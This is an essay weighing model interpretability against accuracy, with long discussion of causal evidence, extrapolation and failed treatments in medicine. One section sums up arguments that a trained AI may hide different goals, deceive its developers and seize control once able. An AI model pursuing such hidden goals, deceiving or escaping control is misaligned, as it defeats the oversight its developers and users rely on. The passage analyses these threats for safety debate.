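Health surveys are a good example of noisy data. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, trained ten kinds of model to pick out people who had had a heart attack among 442,067 respondents to an American telephone survey. The readable one was an *explainable boosting machine*, which works by addition:

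score = baseline + f(age) + g(smoking) + h(general health) + …

A person can view each function as a curve or chart, and the model can also include terms for pairs of features. The model scored 0.843 on the measure on which the criminal-face network scored 0.954, and the best of the ten scored 0.844. The choice of questions mattered far more than the choice of model. Every model had scored about 0.89 until the researchers removed two questions that mostly reflect an existing diagnosis, such as whether the person had ever had a chest scan.

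Bin Tareaf and colleagues also used their ability to read the model to correct a difference in how well it identified heart attacks in women and men. With a single cut-off score, it identified 75.4% of the women who had had heart attacks and 89.0% of the men. The researchers edited the terms that involved sex and adjusted the baseline for each group, which reduced the average gap from about 13 percentage points to one. But setting separate cut-offs for women and men did about as well, and also worked on an opaque model. Reading the model helped the researchers see how sex affected the score through age, general health and smoking, but they could have reduced the gap without knowing this.

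The match looks much worse across a wider range of tables. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, checked 1,053 datasets by hand and kept 51 that represented real prediction tasks. They rank models on these with Elo ratings, as chess players are ranked, so that a lead of 400 points means an expected win in 91% of comparisons. In the ranking that *TabAbax* (2026) gives, the best explainable boosting machine has 1,254 points and an average rank of 55 among 99 entries. The leader, Kumo-Tabular, has 1,957. The expected share of wins for the leader is

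1 / (1 + 10^(−703/400)) ≈ 98%

However, an Elo rating counts wins and ignores their size. The best opaque model in the heart study would count as winning even though it led by only 0.001. So the ranking refutes any general claim that readable models do just as well on tabular data, but a hospital or court would still have to measure how much accuracy it would lose on its own problem by using a readable model.

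It would also have to check that people can read the model. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, complains that the charts inside supposedly transparent models are often so jagged that nobody can compare them with what experts know. Koike's own model adds up 15 simple shapes, each a single hill or valley over two features. On a diabetes survey it scored 0.824, against 0.831 for an explainable boosting machine with paired terms. On bicycle rentals its typical error was a third larger. Readability can also lengthen training. When Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets, the methods that search for especially compact models took much longer to train.

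Some researchers make only part of a network readable. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) replaces the last step of a network with a weighted average of known examples, so a user can see which examples counted towards a prediction and by how much. Accuracy on 55 datasets matched that of existing models. However, the rest of the network still determines which examples count as similar, and the user cannot follow how it does so.

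Rudin's milder rule fits these mixed results better than the stricter one. It requires developers to try a readable model and publish the difference in accuracy, which gives buyers the figure they need whether the difference is zero or large. The rule helps little where no readable model performs nearly as well, as is usually the case with language models.

### Reasons that people can examine and contest

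Tests measure how a system performs across many people, but someone who has been refused a loan wants to know about that one decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, gives people rights against certain automated decisions, including the right to have a human step in and to contest the result. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people have a right to explanation because they need explanations to speak up for themselves effectively. On this view, an accurate system can still treat people badly if those it gets wrong cannot show the mistake.

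Critics reply that banks and public offices rarely explain decisions made by people this fully, so demanding it only from software is a double standard. They also doubt that most people know enough statistics to use an explanation of a complicated model.

*Counterfactual explanations* seem to avoid both problems. They tell people what change would have altered the result, for example that the bank would have approved the loan if their income had been $5,000 higher. Anyone can understand that, and a developer can produce it by trying different inputs, without looking inside the model. Huang and Grote (2026) argue in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that such explanations help people plan their next application but often fail to show them that the last decision was wrong. If the bank's file wrongly includes a missed payment, the statement about income may still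 be true of the model, but the applicant won't learn about the error from it.

Huang and Grote suggest letting people choose a limited number of changes to test. The applicant could then check whether a clean payment record would have changed the decision. This helps only an applicant who already suspects the mistake, and showing people the data the bank holds on them would reveal it more directly. Part of what people need to contest a decision is therefore access to their records, which a bank can provide without understanding its model. But to assess a complaint that the model gives too much weight to a correct fact, someone has to know how the model uses that fact.

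Some medical ethicists think a doctor who merely passes on a program's answer gives worse care than one who can explain it, even if the answer is right. A patient who hears an alarming diagnosis may refuse to believe it unless the doctor can explain how they reached it. A patient choosing between treatments may care more about pain or clear thinking than about a few extra months of life, and a program's recommendation may be based on the opposite priority. People are also more likely to put up with side effects if they know what the treatment is for. These ethicists allow two exceptions. A doctor may use a program whose suggestions they can confirm for themselves, as a writer uses a spellchecker, and may use an opaque one for a desperately ill patient who consents and has little to lose.

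The main objection to this argument is London's comparison with lithium, which doctors prescribe without knowing why it works. Defenders of the argument answer that a doctor still knows why they chose lithium for a particular patient. The doctor knows the diagnosis, can look up lithium's success rate in trials, and can check whether the trials included people of the patient's age. If a network recommends a treatment, the doctor may not know which facts about the patient affected the recommendation.

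This answer works best against a program that combines small pieces of evidence to recommend a treatment nobody has tried for the patient's illness. It is less convincing against a program that has had its own trial. A doctor using the Swedish breast-screening software can look up its success rate and the ages of the women in the trial, just as a doctor prescribing lithium can look up its trial results. In both cases the doctor knows how well the tool or drug has performed, but how it works remains poorly understood.

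Opacity may also make an accurate program less useful in practice. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard argue in *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* that preferring accuracy regardless of how people respond to it can also be a "lethal prejudice", to use London's phrase. Doctors sometimes stop following a program after seeing it make a mistake, even when it does better than they do, and they seem more likely to stop when they find it opaque. A slightly less accurate program that doctors understand and use could then help more patients. This prediction is plausible, but a trial can test it. The Swedish trial measured what radiologists and software achieved together, so its result already reflects any reluctance among the radiologists.

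When researchers ask people to choose between accuracy and explanation, they tend to put accuracy first in medicine. Van der Veer and colleagues (2021) convened two citizens' juries in Britain, each with 18 members who deliberated for five days. As *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* acknowledges, the jurors cared less about explanation in health care than elsewhere. In the other scenarios, on recruitment and criminal justice, they rated explanation at least as highly as accuracy. Nussberger and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, found over seven studies with 2,475 participants that people wanted explanations most when the stakes were high. When an explanation meant less accuracy, however, they chose accuracy in those same high-stakes cases.

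The difference between medicine and hiring makes sense because a patient and a hospital both want the right diagnosis, while an employer and a rejected applicant may disagree about what a good decision would be. Still, surveys of what most people prefer cannot establish what an institution owes the few people it has misjudged.

### Failures that nobody can undo

In 2004 Merck withdrew Vioxx, a drug that targeted COX-2, because it increased the risk of heart attacks. That was a terrible way to learn about the danger, but the knowledge made later patients safer. The argument for understanding before use is strongest where a failure would leave nobody able to apply the lesson.

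Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make this argument about advanced AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They start from the fact that developers grow AI systems instead of designing them, since training sets the weights and nobody chooses the goals that the weights come to represent. A system can therefore behave as its developers want during training while pursuing a different goal that shows only when its circumstances change. They compare training to evolution, which favoured human ancestors who liked energy-rich food. The descendants of those ancestors invented sweeteners that contain no energy.

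Yudkowsky and Soares then consider a system powerful enough to defeat any human attempt to stop it. Its developers can test weaker systems, or test the same system while it has no real opportunity to seize control. They cannot safely test how it behaves once it has that opportunity, because a bad result would kill everyone running the test. The book compares this with a space probe, which engineers cannot bring back for repairs after launch. Engineers sometimes get probes right the first time, but they can base their calculations on well-tested physics, and AI developers have nothing similar. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that governments should stop the development of such systems by international agreement.

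The point about testing is sound. Using tests under safe conditions to predict behaviour under dangerous ones is an extreme case of extrapolation, and more tests do not remove the difference between the conditions. But the argument also depends on training producing harmful goals, and on the dangerous stage arriving without enough warning from weaker systems. If ability grows gradually, developers may see smaller versions of the same failures and correct them. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a fix that works on a weak system may fail on one that is able to get around it. No record of past cases can settle this. Their prediction is itself first-principles reasoning about a complicated system, so London's doubts about plausible medical theories apply to it as well.

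Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, agrees that developers do not understand their AI systems but proposes a different remedy. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei also describes these systems as grown more than built. Because developers cannot see what a model has learned, they cannot rule out that it has learned to deceive people, and they find it hard to know what dangerous information someone might extract from it. Opacity also keeps AI out of work such as mortgage lending, where the law may require an explanation for each decision. Amodei wanted a test, similar to a medical scan, that would find most of a model's faults before release. Interpretability researchers can so far explain only parts of what large models do, but Amodei hoped they would have such a test by 2027. The essay describes a race between interpretability research and AI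 progress, since models might become extremely powerful at about the same time.

Amodei also wrote that this lack of understanding is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology", which is wrong if it refers to products in use. Bayer sold aspirin for 72 years before Vane found that it blocks the production of prostaglandins, and regulators have approved cell therapies whose mechanism nobody knows.

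A more defensible claim is that neural networks combine, apparently for the first time, a product nobody understands with such a wide range of uses and such rapid change. Bayer's chemists didn't understand the human body, but they knew the structure of the molecule they were selling. With a neural network, nobody understands the product itself. Farmers also bred wheat and cattle for thousands of years without knowing that genes existed, but a new breed of cow takes years to develop and remains similar to earlier breeds. The case for interpretability doesn't depend on neural networks being unprecedented, since a danger can be serious whether or not it has happened before.

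In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei argues more precisely that understanding how a model works might let developers infer what it would do in situations they cannot stage. Similarly, opening a watch that keeps good time can reveal a worn part that will stop it next month, a fault that cannot be detected by listening to it tick. Amodei treats interpretability as one safeguard among several, together with better training, monitoring of models in use, and legislation. He rejects the view that powerful AI is bound to turn against people as too confident a conclusion from an abstract argument.

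Anthropic has kept selling its models while this research continues, so Amodei evidently doesn't think understanding must come before all use. He thinks the need for understanding grows with the harm a system could do if it failed. Yudkowsky and Soares would accept that, but they think a system able to escape human control needs more understanding than anyone is likely to have by the time somebody can build it.

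## The case for weighing trials and mechanisms together

Philosophers of medicine who want to weigh trials and knowledge of mechanisms together disagree about how much of each is enough and whether good evidence of one kind can make up for a lack of the other.

### What it takes to establish a cause

In *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*, Russo and Williamson (2007) argued that scientists need two kinds of evidence to establish that a treatment causes recovery. The first is evidence that the treatment makes a difference, for example that people who take a drug recover more often than similar people who don't. The second is evidence of a mechanism that links the treatment to recovery. Philosophers call this the Russo–Williamson thesis.

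It helps to have both kinds of evidence because a difference between two groups can have many explanations. In *Establishing causal claims in medicine*, Williamson (2019) lists a dozen besides causation. For example, the people who took a drug may have been healthier to begin with, their doctors may have treated them differently, or the researchers may have measured so many outcomes that one was likely to differ by chance. The World Health Organization's cancer agency faced this problem when it assessed whether mobile phones cause cancer. The largest study found that the heaviest users had more of certain cancers, and a large Swedish study had similar results. But the evidence of a mechanism was weak, and the agency neither ruled out causation nor considered it established.

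The thesis's most disputed example comes from Vienna's maternity hospital in the 1840s. Childbed fever, an infection that follows birth, killed about 10% of new mothers in the hospital's first division and little more than 3% in its second. Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor there, concluded that doctors and students in the first division were carrying something from autopsies to the women they examined. The second division trained midwives, who did no autopsies. Semmelweis made everyone who had done an autopsy wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and the first division's death rate fell to that of the second.

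Many doctors still rejected Semmelweis's explanation. Russo and Williamson take this as support for their thesis, since nobody yet had a germ theory of disease to explain why washing would help. Howick (2011) draws the opposite lesson in *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning*, arguing that many mothers and babies would have lived if hospitals had acted on the death rates alone.

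Semmelweis did have some evidence of a mechanism, however. Scholl (2012), in *Causal inference, mechanisms, and the Semmelweis case*, points out that the death rates showed that washing worked but not why. Traces of chlorine on the doctors' hands might have been curing the women. To show why washing worked, Semmelweis did nine experiments in which he put pus and similar fluids into the wombs of rabbits. The rabbits died with damage much like that of childbed fever. The experiments were crude, with no untreated rabbits for comparison and far more fluid than a doctor's hands would carry. One opponent thought it obvious that such treatment would make an animal ill. But Joseph Skoda, who had taught Semmelweis, thought that if the experiments succeeded, they would matter more than further hospital statistics.

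Williamson distinguishes establishing that something is a cause from acting as though it were one. People can reasonably act first when the action is easy or delay is harmful, and hand-washing took little effort while the fever was killing one mother in ten. This distinction answers Howick's complaint, because the hospital could have insisted on washing while its professors went on arguing about the cause. But it also makes the thesis less useful to someone choosing a treatment, who may have good reason to act long before anyone has established that the treatment works.

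### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Howick lists treatments that doctors accepted without knowing the mechanism, including aspirin, general anaesthetics and deep brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes calm the tremors of Parkinson's disease. Williamson replies that the thesis only requires evidence that some mechanism exists. If enough good, independent trials find a large effect, researchers have ruled out the other explanations, and no established theory conflicts with the result, then there must be a mechanism, even if nobody can describe it. Williamson adds that trials rarely meet all these conditions, so evidence from laboratories and animals usually matters too.

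Howick objects that this reply is circular, because it infers the mechanism from the effect that the mechanism was supposed to help establish. The reply also weakens the thesis, because the fact that a drug must work somehow gives no support to someone who wants to know how it works before taking it.

The thesis still conflicts with a strict preference for randomised trials. Some newborn babies have lungs too immature to put enough oxygen into the blood, and doctors developed a machine that does it outside the body. In early studies without random assignment, survival rose from about 20% to about 80%. Doctors nevertheless ran at least six randomised trials, and babies in the comparison groups died. Williamson thinks the trials were unnecessary because the effect was huge and doctors knew in detail how the machine produced it. That seems right, but the argument depended on both facts, since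 without the survival figures doctors would have had only a convincing account of why the machine ought to help.

### When to trust reasoning from mechanisms

Many harmful treatments have had convincing explanations of why they should work. In *Evidence-based mechanistic reasoning* (2010), Jeremy Howick, Paul Glasziou and Jeffrey Aronson therefore proposed two conditions for relying on such explanations. The chain of causes from the treatment to the result must have no gaps, and the reasoning must allow for chance and for the complexity of the body.

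To meet the first condition, researchers must identify every mechanism between the treatment and an outcome patients care about, such as living longer, and establish how each one behaves under treatment. Doctors who prescribed drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack had traced the mechanisms only as far as the heartbeat, and a randomised trial later found that the drugs increased deaths. The second condition is necessary because most mechanisms in the body only change the odds of a result, and a drug can act through several of them at once. Howick cites a list of 67 drugs that sometimes worsen the problem they are meant to treat.

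Howick's example of reasoning that meets both conditions is the use of radiotherapy to treat large goitres, swellings of the thyroid gland that can press on the windpipe. Radiotherapy shrinks goitres, so it should make breathing easier. A trial confirmed this, and Howick doubts that the trial was needed or even ethical. But earlier clinical studies had shown that radiotherapy shrinks goitres and seldom does serious harm. Only the last step, from a wider airway to easier breathing, relied on mechanics alone. The example therefore supports combining trials with mechanisms, but only weakly supports the view that doctors can do without trials.

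It is also hard to know in advance that a chain has no gaps, because people cannot notice a missing link they have never heard of. Every swallowed drug passes through the body's metabolism, and Howick describes a published chart of metabolism with 49 notes, some of them marking steps that are still unknown. Aronson (2016) later took a stricter line in *When I use a word . . . Mechanisms and evidence*, calling it "a capital mistake" to justify a treatment by its mechanism before showing that the expected result occurs.

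### "It works somewhere" and "it will work for us"

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright separates the claim that a treatment works somewhere from the claim that it will work for us. In an ideal randomised trial, the two groups are alike in everything that affects the outcome except the treatment. If more people recover in the treated group, the treatment must have caused some of those recoveries. That conclusion covers only the people in the trial, so even an ideal trial leaves open whether the treatment will work for a doctor's own patients.

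Cartwright (2011) argues in *A philosopher's view of the long road from RCTs to effectiveness* that the usual advice to apply a trial's result to similar people is hard to put into practice. Researchers run trials because they don't know all the factors that matter, so they can't say in which respects the new patients have to be similar. She suggests looking for a *capacity*, meaning a stable power to promote an outcome across a wide range of conditions. The Heimlich manoeuvre, a thrust to the abdomen that clears a blocked airway, has such a power because it depends on anatomy that almost everyone shares. Establishing a capacity generally takes some understanding of why the treatment works, and a few trials are not enough.

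In *Knowing what we are talking about* (2013), Cartwright requires evidence of two facts before a result from one place counts as evidence about another. The policy must be able to play the same causal role in both places, and at least some people in the new place must have everything else the policy needs to work.

*Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation* (Howick, Glasziou and Aronson, 2013) retells one of Cartwright's examples. A programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu gave food, health care and advice to mothers and young children, and severe malnutrition among children under two fell by at least a third. Bangladesh copied the programme, and independent reviewers found little sign that it had any effect. The food would presumably have nourished Bangladeshi children just as well, but families often used it to replace meals or gave it to other relatives.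 The programme also taught mothers about nutrition, but men did the shopping and mothers-in-law ran many households.

Cartwright has since developed a procedure for finding such obstacles in advance. In *Does this policy work here?*, Cartwright, Munro and Kelters (2025) advise planners to write down each step by which a policy should work, then list what each step needs, what could stop it and what could protect it. For example, a tax on sugary drinks might reduce sales because people dislike paying more, and also because the higher price reminds them of health warnings. The second effect could happen in Barbados, where the government presented its tax as a health measure, but it requires customers to care about their health and connect the price with the tax. Planners therefore need to know which effect they are counting on before they can tell whether their town has what the tax needs to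 work.

Howick and colleagues are less hopeful. They imagine consultants who notice the problem in Bangladesh and deliver the food straight to the mothers, angering husbands and mothers-in-law, who become abusive. Nobody tried this, but it is a fair warning that someone can know why a policy failed without knowing what a remedy would do.

### The extrapolator's circle

Extrapolating from animals to people also raises a logical difficulty, which the philosopher Daniel Steel calls the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). A result in rats is a good guide to humans only if the relevant mechanisms are similar. But if researchers already knew the human mechanism well enough to judge that similarity, they would not need the study in rats.

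Steel's solution is to compare only part of the mechanism. Researchers first work out the full mechanism in the animal, then check in humans the stages most likely to differ. They can often skip an early stage, because any difference there that matters should also show up later.

Steel's example is aflatoxin, a poison made by moulds that grow on food. It causes cancer in rats, but researchers did not find this effect in mice, and nobody could ethically feed it to people to see which animal they resemble. The body processes aflatoxin in two phases. The first is similar in all three species. In the second, mice are very good at making the poison harmless, while rats and humans are not, so rats are the better guide to its effects in humans. However, Trott notes in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* that the human cells were studied in a dish and the rat cells in a living animal, which might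 account for some of the differences between them.

Howick and colleagues argue that Steel has not escaped the extrapolator's circle, because the comparison used human studies that made the rat studies redundant. But their own description of the evidence suggests that researchers needed both. They point out that the human research on the second phase was laboratory work on blood samples, which could not show whether anyone gets cancer. The rat studies showed that the whole chain ends in tumours, and the blood samples showed that people resemble rats at the stage where mice differ.

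A more serious problem is knowing which stages to compare. By 1982 researchers had established that DEHP, a chemical used to soften plastics, causes cancer in animals. In 2000 the World Health Organization's cancer agency lowered its rating of the danger to people, because the chemical seemed to cause liver tumours in rats and mice by a route that doesn't matter in humans. The agency raised the rating in 2011 after researchers found other routes, some of which matter in humans. Social mechanisms may be even harder to compare. In *Extrapolation of causal effects*, Khosrowi doubts that Steel's method will help with typical questions in economics and public policy.

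Knowledge of mechanisms is more dependable as a warning against extrapolating from a trial than as a justification for it. The drug benoxaprofen did well in trials on people aged 18 to 65, then killed a number of elderly patients. The liver breaks the drug down, and doctors already knew that the liver works less well in frail old people. That one difference was enough to cast doubt on applying the trial results to them, whereas justifying the extrapolation would have meant ruling out every important difference.

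### How a mechanism changes the meaning of a trial

In July 2000 a researcher named Leibovici randomly divided 3,393 hospital patients into two groups and arranged for someone to say a short prayer for one of them. The patients had been in hospital between 1990 and 1996. The group that received the prayer turned out to have had significantly shorter fevers and hospital stays. Hardly anyone would conclude that the prayer changed the past, and Bayes' rule explains why a reader can doubt the conclusion without finding a mistake in the trial:

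chance that it works, given a positive trial = (prior × power) / (prior × power + (1 − prior) × false-positive rate)

The *prior* is the probability, before the trial, that the treatment works. *Power* is the chance that a trial of a working treatment will come out positive, typically 80%. The *false-positive rate* is the same chance for a treatment that does nothing, typically 5%.

If 1,000 treatments each have a 10% prior probability of working, about 100 of them work, and 80 of those get a positive trial. Of the 900 that do nothing, 45 also get a positive trial. So 80 of the 125 positive results, or 64%, are correct. If the prior is instead 0.1%, because the treatments would have to act in a way that conflicts with well-tested science, only one in 1,000 works, while about 50 useless ones get a positive trial. The chance that a positive result is correct is then about 1.6%.

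Further trials can overcome a low prior if each has its own independent chance of error:

| Prior | After one positive trial | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 97% | 99.8% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 20% | 80% |

A sceptic who started at 0.1% should therefore change their mind after a few good trials, as Semmelweis's opponents should have done. But if all three trials share a flaw, the second and third add much less evidence than the table implies.

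A prior can come from the record of similar treatments. About half of the drugs that reach the last stage of testing fail there, so the next one has a prior of around 50%, which a positive trial would raise to 94%. Knowledge of the mechanism can raise or lower the prior. *Reinforced reasoning in medicine* suggests that better-informed reasoning about mechanisms may lead researchers to propose treatments that are more likely to work. Researchers could test this by comparing the success rates of drugs with well-supported and poorly supported mechanisms.

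Nobody has a success rate for prayers about the past, though, so the prior has to be guessed, and the result depends heavily on the guess. After one positive trial, a prior of 1% would give a 14% probability that such prayers work, and a prior of 0.01% would give 0.16%. Williamson warns that this leaves the method open to a "charge of subjectivity". The same dispute arises over homeopathy, whose critics argue that its remedies are too implausible for a few positive trials to count for much. A low prior can also reflect prejudice, as it did when doctors dismissed hand-washing.

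Williamson would instead say that accepted science leaves no room for a mechanism, so the trial has not established a cause. Howick would look for faults in the trial itself. The trial measured several outcomes, it is unclear whether Leibovici had chosen the two positive ones in advance, and the typical stay differed by only a day. These are real faults, but readers probably look harder for faults in a result they already disbelieve. Williamson's approach also depends on a judgement about how well confirmed a theory must be to outweigh a trial. Writing down a prior lets anyone who disagrees try another number and see how much it matters.

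### How much understanding is enough

The practical rule that follows is to demand more understanding as the stakes rise and as the system moves further from the conditions in which people tested it. The stakes can sometimes be put into numbers. If using a treatment brings a benefit when it works and a harm when it doesn't, it is worth using when

chance that it works > harm / (harm + benefit)

If the harm and the benefit are equal, the chance that a treatment works has to be above 50% to justify using it. If the harm is nine times the benefit, the chance has to be above 90%. The treatment that reached 64% after one trial would meet only the first threshold. Hand-washing took a few minutes and caused sore skin, so even a small chance of saving lives was enough to justify it. When a disease is too rare for an ordinary trial, more of the confidence has to come from knowledge of the mechanism,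 as in the US Food and Drug Administration's "plausible mechanism" framework.

Distance from the tested conditions is much harder to measure. If a trial included no one over 60, its result probably holds for someone of 61 but may not hold for someone of 90. Doctors can say this because they know roughly how ageing affects the body, so judging the distance takes some understanding. For neural networks, that understanding is often missing. Nguyen observes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that most predictions about them hold only in closely related settings, whereas the theory of gravity applies to both a falling stone and the Moon. A hospital that buys a new scanner may not know how much the change will affect its diagnostic program.

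Critics can fairly object that the rule leaves the threshold open. Williamson's account requires "sufficiently many" trials of "sufficient quality" and gives no number for either. To use the formula for stakes, somebody must still decide how many missed cancers are as bad as one needless operation. Two hospitals could therefore agree on all the evidence about a program and both follow the rule, even if one installed the program and the other refused.

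## Failures of first-principles reasoning in medicine

The weight that knowledge of a mechanism deserves depends partly on how often it leads to correct predictions. *First-principles reasoning* means predicting what a system will do from general laws and known parts, without first observing the result. Doctors have often reasoned this way about the body, and randomised trials have shown that some of their predictions were badly wrong. One of the best-documented failures involves drugs that doctors gave to heart attack survivors in the 1980s.

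### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

About 8 to 15% of people who recovered from a heart attack died within the next year, according to the trial's registry record, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*. Half of these deaths were sudden, presumably because the heart lost its rhythm. Patients whose hearts often produced extra beats, which start too early in the lower chambers, were at higher risk. Doctors had drugs that suppressed extra beats, so they reasoned in three steps:

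1. After a heart attack, people with frequent extra beats are more likely to die suddenly.
2. The drugs suppress extra beats.
3. Therefore the drugs will prevent sudden deaths.

The third step assumes that extra beats help cause the fatal loss of rhythm, but they might only be a sign that the heart is badly damaged.

The trial's planners at the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute knew that nobody had established this. Earlier trials of drugs for irregular heartbeats had shown no significant benefit, except for trials of beta-blockers, which also affect the heart in other ways. But most of the earlier trials were small and had not selected patients with frequent extra beats.

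In June 1987, 27 centres began recruiting heart attack survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour but few or no symptoms from them. Doctors first used a portable monitor to find a drug that suppressed each patient's extra beats. Only patients who responded were then randomly assigned to receive either that drug or a placebo. By the end of March 1989, 1,727 of 2,309 recruits had qualified. Because the drugs had already suppressed extra beats in all of these patients, the trial tested the third step almost in isolation.

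In April 1989 the trial's safety board found that 56 of 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of 725 taking the dummy pill, as *Preliminary report* (1989) records. The investigators stopped giving both drugs. They were already on the market, and Maloney (1989), in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, cites the manufacturers' estimate that more than 200,000 Americans were taking them, though not all for this purpose. Journal Watch (1991) gives the final totals, which break down as follows:

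| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Dummy pill (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Not the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

Over an average of ten months, 8.3% of patients taking the drugs died, compared with 3.5% of those taking a placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 people treated.

The third step was false. But if the extra beats had merely been a harmless sign of damage, suppressing them should have made no difference to the death rate. Instead, it more than doubled, so the drugs must also have been doing something the reasoning left out.

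Greenberg, Dwyer and colleagues (1995), in *Interaction of ischaemia and encainide/flecainide treatment*, used the trial's records to count sudden deaths, non-fatal heart attacks and cases of new or worsening angina (chest pain from a poor blood supply to the heart). The totals were almost the same, 131 on the drugs and 129 on the dummy pill, but 55 of the 131 were fatal, compared with 17 of the 129. The drugs apparently made these events harder to survive without making them more common.

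A likely reason is that flecainide slows the electrical signal that makes the heart contract. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues, 2026) explains that this signal already travels slowly and unevenly through muscle that is short of blood. If a drug slows it further, the signal can circle a damaged patch, return to muscle that has had time to recover, and trigger it again. This explanation fits the data well, but researchers arrived at it after seeing the deaths.

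The investigators continued with a third drug, moricizine, in patients at higher risk, but stopped that part early too, as *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 patients not taking it.

Theory can also make a good heart drug look dangerous. Amiodarone lengthens the QT interval on a heart tracing, which regulators treat as a warning sign of a dangerous heart rhythm, but the drug seldom causes that rhythm. *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* suggests that current screening rules might have kept amiodarone off the market if it had not already been in use.

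### Beta-carotene and radical mastectomy

In the 1980s beta-carotene, the orange pigment in carrots, looked like a promising way to prevent lung cancer. It is an antioxidant, so it can neutralise reactive molecules that damage DNA. The Carotene and Retinol Efficacy Trial gave either beta-carotene with vitamin A or dummy pills to 18,314 smokers, former smokers and people who had worked with asbestos. After an average of four years, the group taking the supplements had a 28% higher rate of lung cancer (95% confidence interval 4% to 57%) and a 17% higher rate of death from any cause. The investigators stopped the trial 21 months early, according to *Effects of a combination of beta carotene and vitamin A*. A trial in 29,133 male smokers also found harm from beta-carotene, while one in 22,071 male doctors found no effect.

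Observation without random assignment failed along with first-principles reasoning. *The effect of β-carotene on the mortality of male smokers* notes that studies of disease in whole populations had also suggested a benefit. It mentions laboratory work from the 1980s in which beta-carotene prevented oxidation when oxygen was scarce but promoted it when oxygen was plentiful. In hindsight, that result looks like a warning about the lungs, which are rich in oxygen. Researchers still know little about which people beta-carotene harms, but the US Preventive Services Task Force recommends against taking it to prevent cancer.

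Radical mastectomy was based on a theory of how breast cancer spreads. William Halsted, an American surgeon, thought the cancer grew outwards from the breast, first into neighbouring tissue and the lymph nodes and only then to distant organs. He therefore tried to cure it by removing the breast, the chest muscles and the nodes in the armpit. The operation seemed to confirm the theory, because it cut the rate at which cancer returned near the scar from about 60% to 6%, according to *Oncoplastic and reconstructive breast surgery*.

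In the 1970s another surgeon, Bernard Fisher, proposed that cancer cells often enter the bloodstream before anyone can detect a tumour. If so, the extent of the surgery should make little difference to survival. A trial begun in 1971 tested this in 1,665 women. *Twenty-five-year follow-up of a randomized trial* (2002) found no significant difference in survival between radical mastectomy and less extensive operations. Among women whose nodes seemed free of cancer, the death rate after removal of the breast alone was 1.03 times that after the radical operation (95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.23).

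*Entrenched practices and other biases* (Montini and Graham, 2015) describes how fees, professional rivalry and routine also helped to sustain the operation after evidence had turned against it. When a patient's cancer came back, surgeons could say they had operated too late or not radically enough, so they did not count the failure against the theory.

Fisher had also reasoned from a mechanism, and his prediction was correct, but his theory may now be causing errors too. In *ASBrS Keynote Address*, Mann (2025) argues that many of the small tumours that screening finds today have not spread, so some women are having radiotherapy and drugs they don't need. Mann quotes a colleague as saying that a hypothesis named after a person had "ceased to be a theory and became a bias". In one study, doctors used MRI scans to check for further tumours and omitted radiotherapy in 201 women who seemed to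 have only one. After five years, cancer had returned in the breast in about 1% of them. That is encouraging, but the study had no randomised comparison group.

### The amyloid theory of Alzheimer's disease

People with Alzheimer's disease have clumps, or plaques, of a protein fragment called amyloid-beta in their brains. Rare inherited forms of the disease come from mutations that affect how the body makes this fragment. According to the amyloid theory, build-up of the fragment starts the disease, so removing it or preventing it from forming should help.

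For years, drugs based on this theory failed. Verubecestat reduced amyloid-beta in the fluid around the brain by more than 60% but did not slow patients' decline. London, who used the theory as an example in 2019, said these failures might mean that the theory was false or only that amyloid was hard to attack effectively. Then in 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration approved the antibody aducanumab, mainly because it removed plaques, although its two large trials had given conflicting results on whether it helped patients. The approval rested on the same kind of assumption as the use of the heart drugs, that improving a measurement linked to a disease would improve the patient's health. The manufacturer has since withdrawn aducanumab.

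Two later antibodies have better evidence. In *Lecanemab in Early Alzheimer's Disease*, van Dyck and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 1,795 people to lecanemab or a placebo for 18 months. Clinicians scored their memory, judgement and everyday abilities from 0 to 18, with higher scores being worse. Scores rose by 1.21 points on lecanemab and 1.66 on the placebo, a difference of 0.45. *Donanemab in Early Symptomatic Alzheimer Disease* (Sims and colleagues, 2023) reports a difference of 0.7 on the same scale over about the same time. Removing amyloid therefore does slow decline in people with early disease.

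Doctors disagree about whether the benefit is large enough to matter. Critics point to research suggesting that clinicians notice a meaningful change in a patient only when the score moves by about one to two points. That is a harsh standard for an 18-month trial in which patients on the placebo declined by only 1.66 points, because a one-point difference would have required lecanemab to slow decline by 60%. If decline is steady, patients on lecanemab took 18 months to decline as far as patients on the placebo did in about 13.

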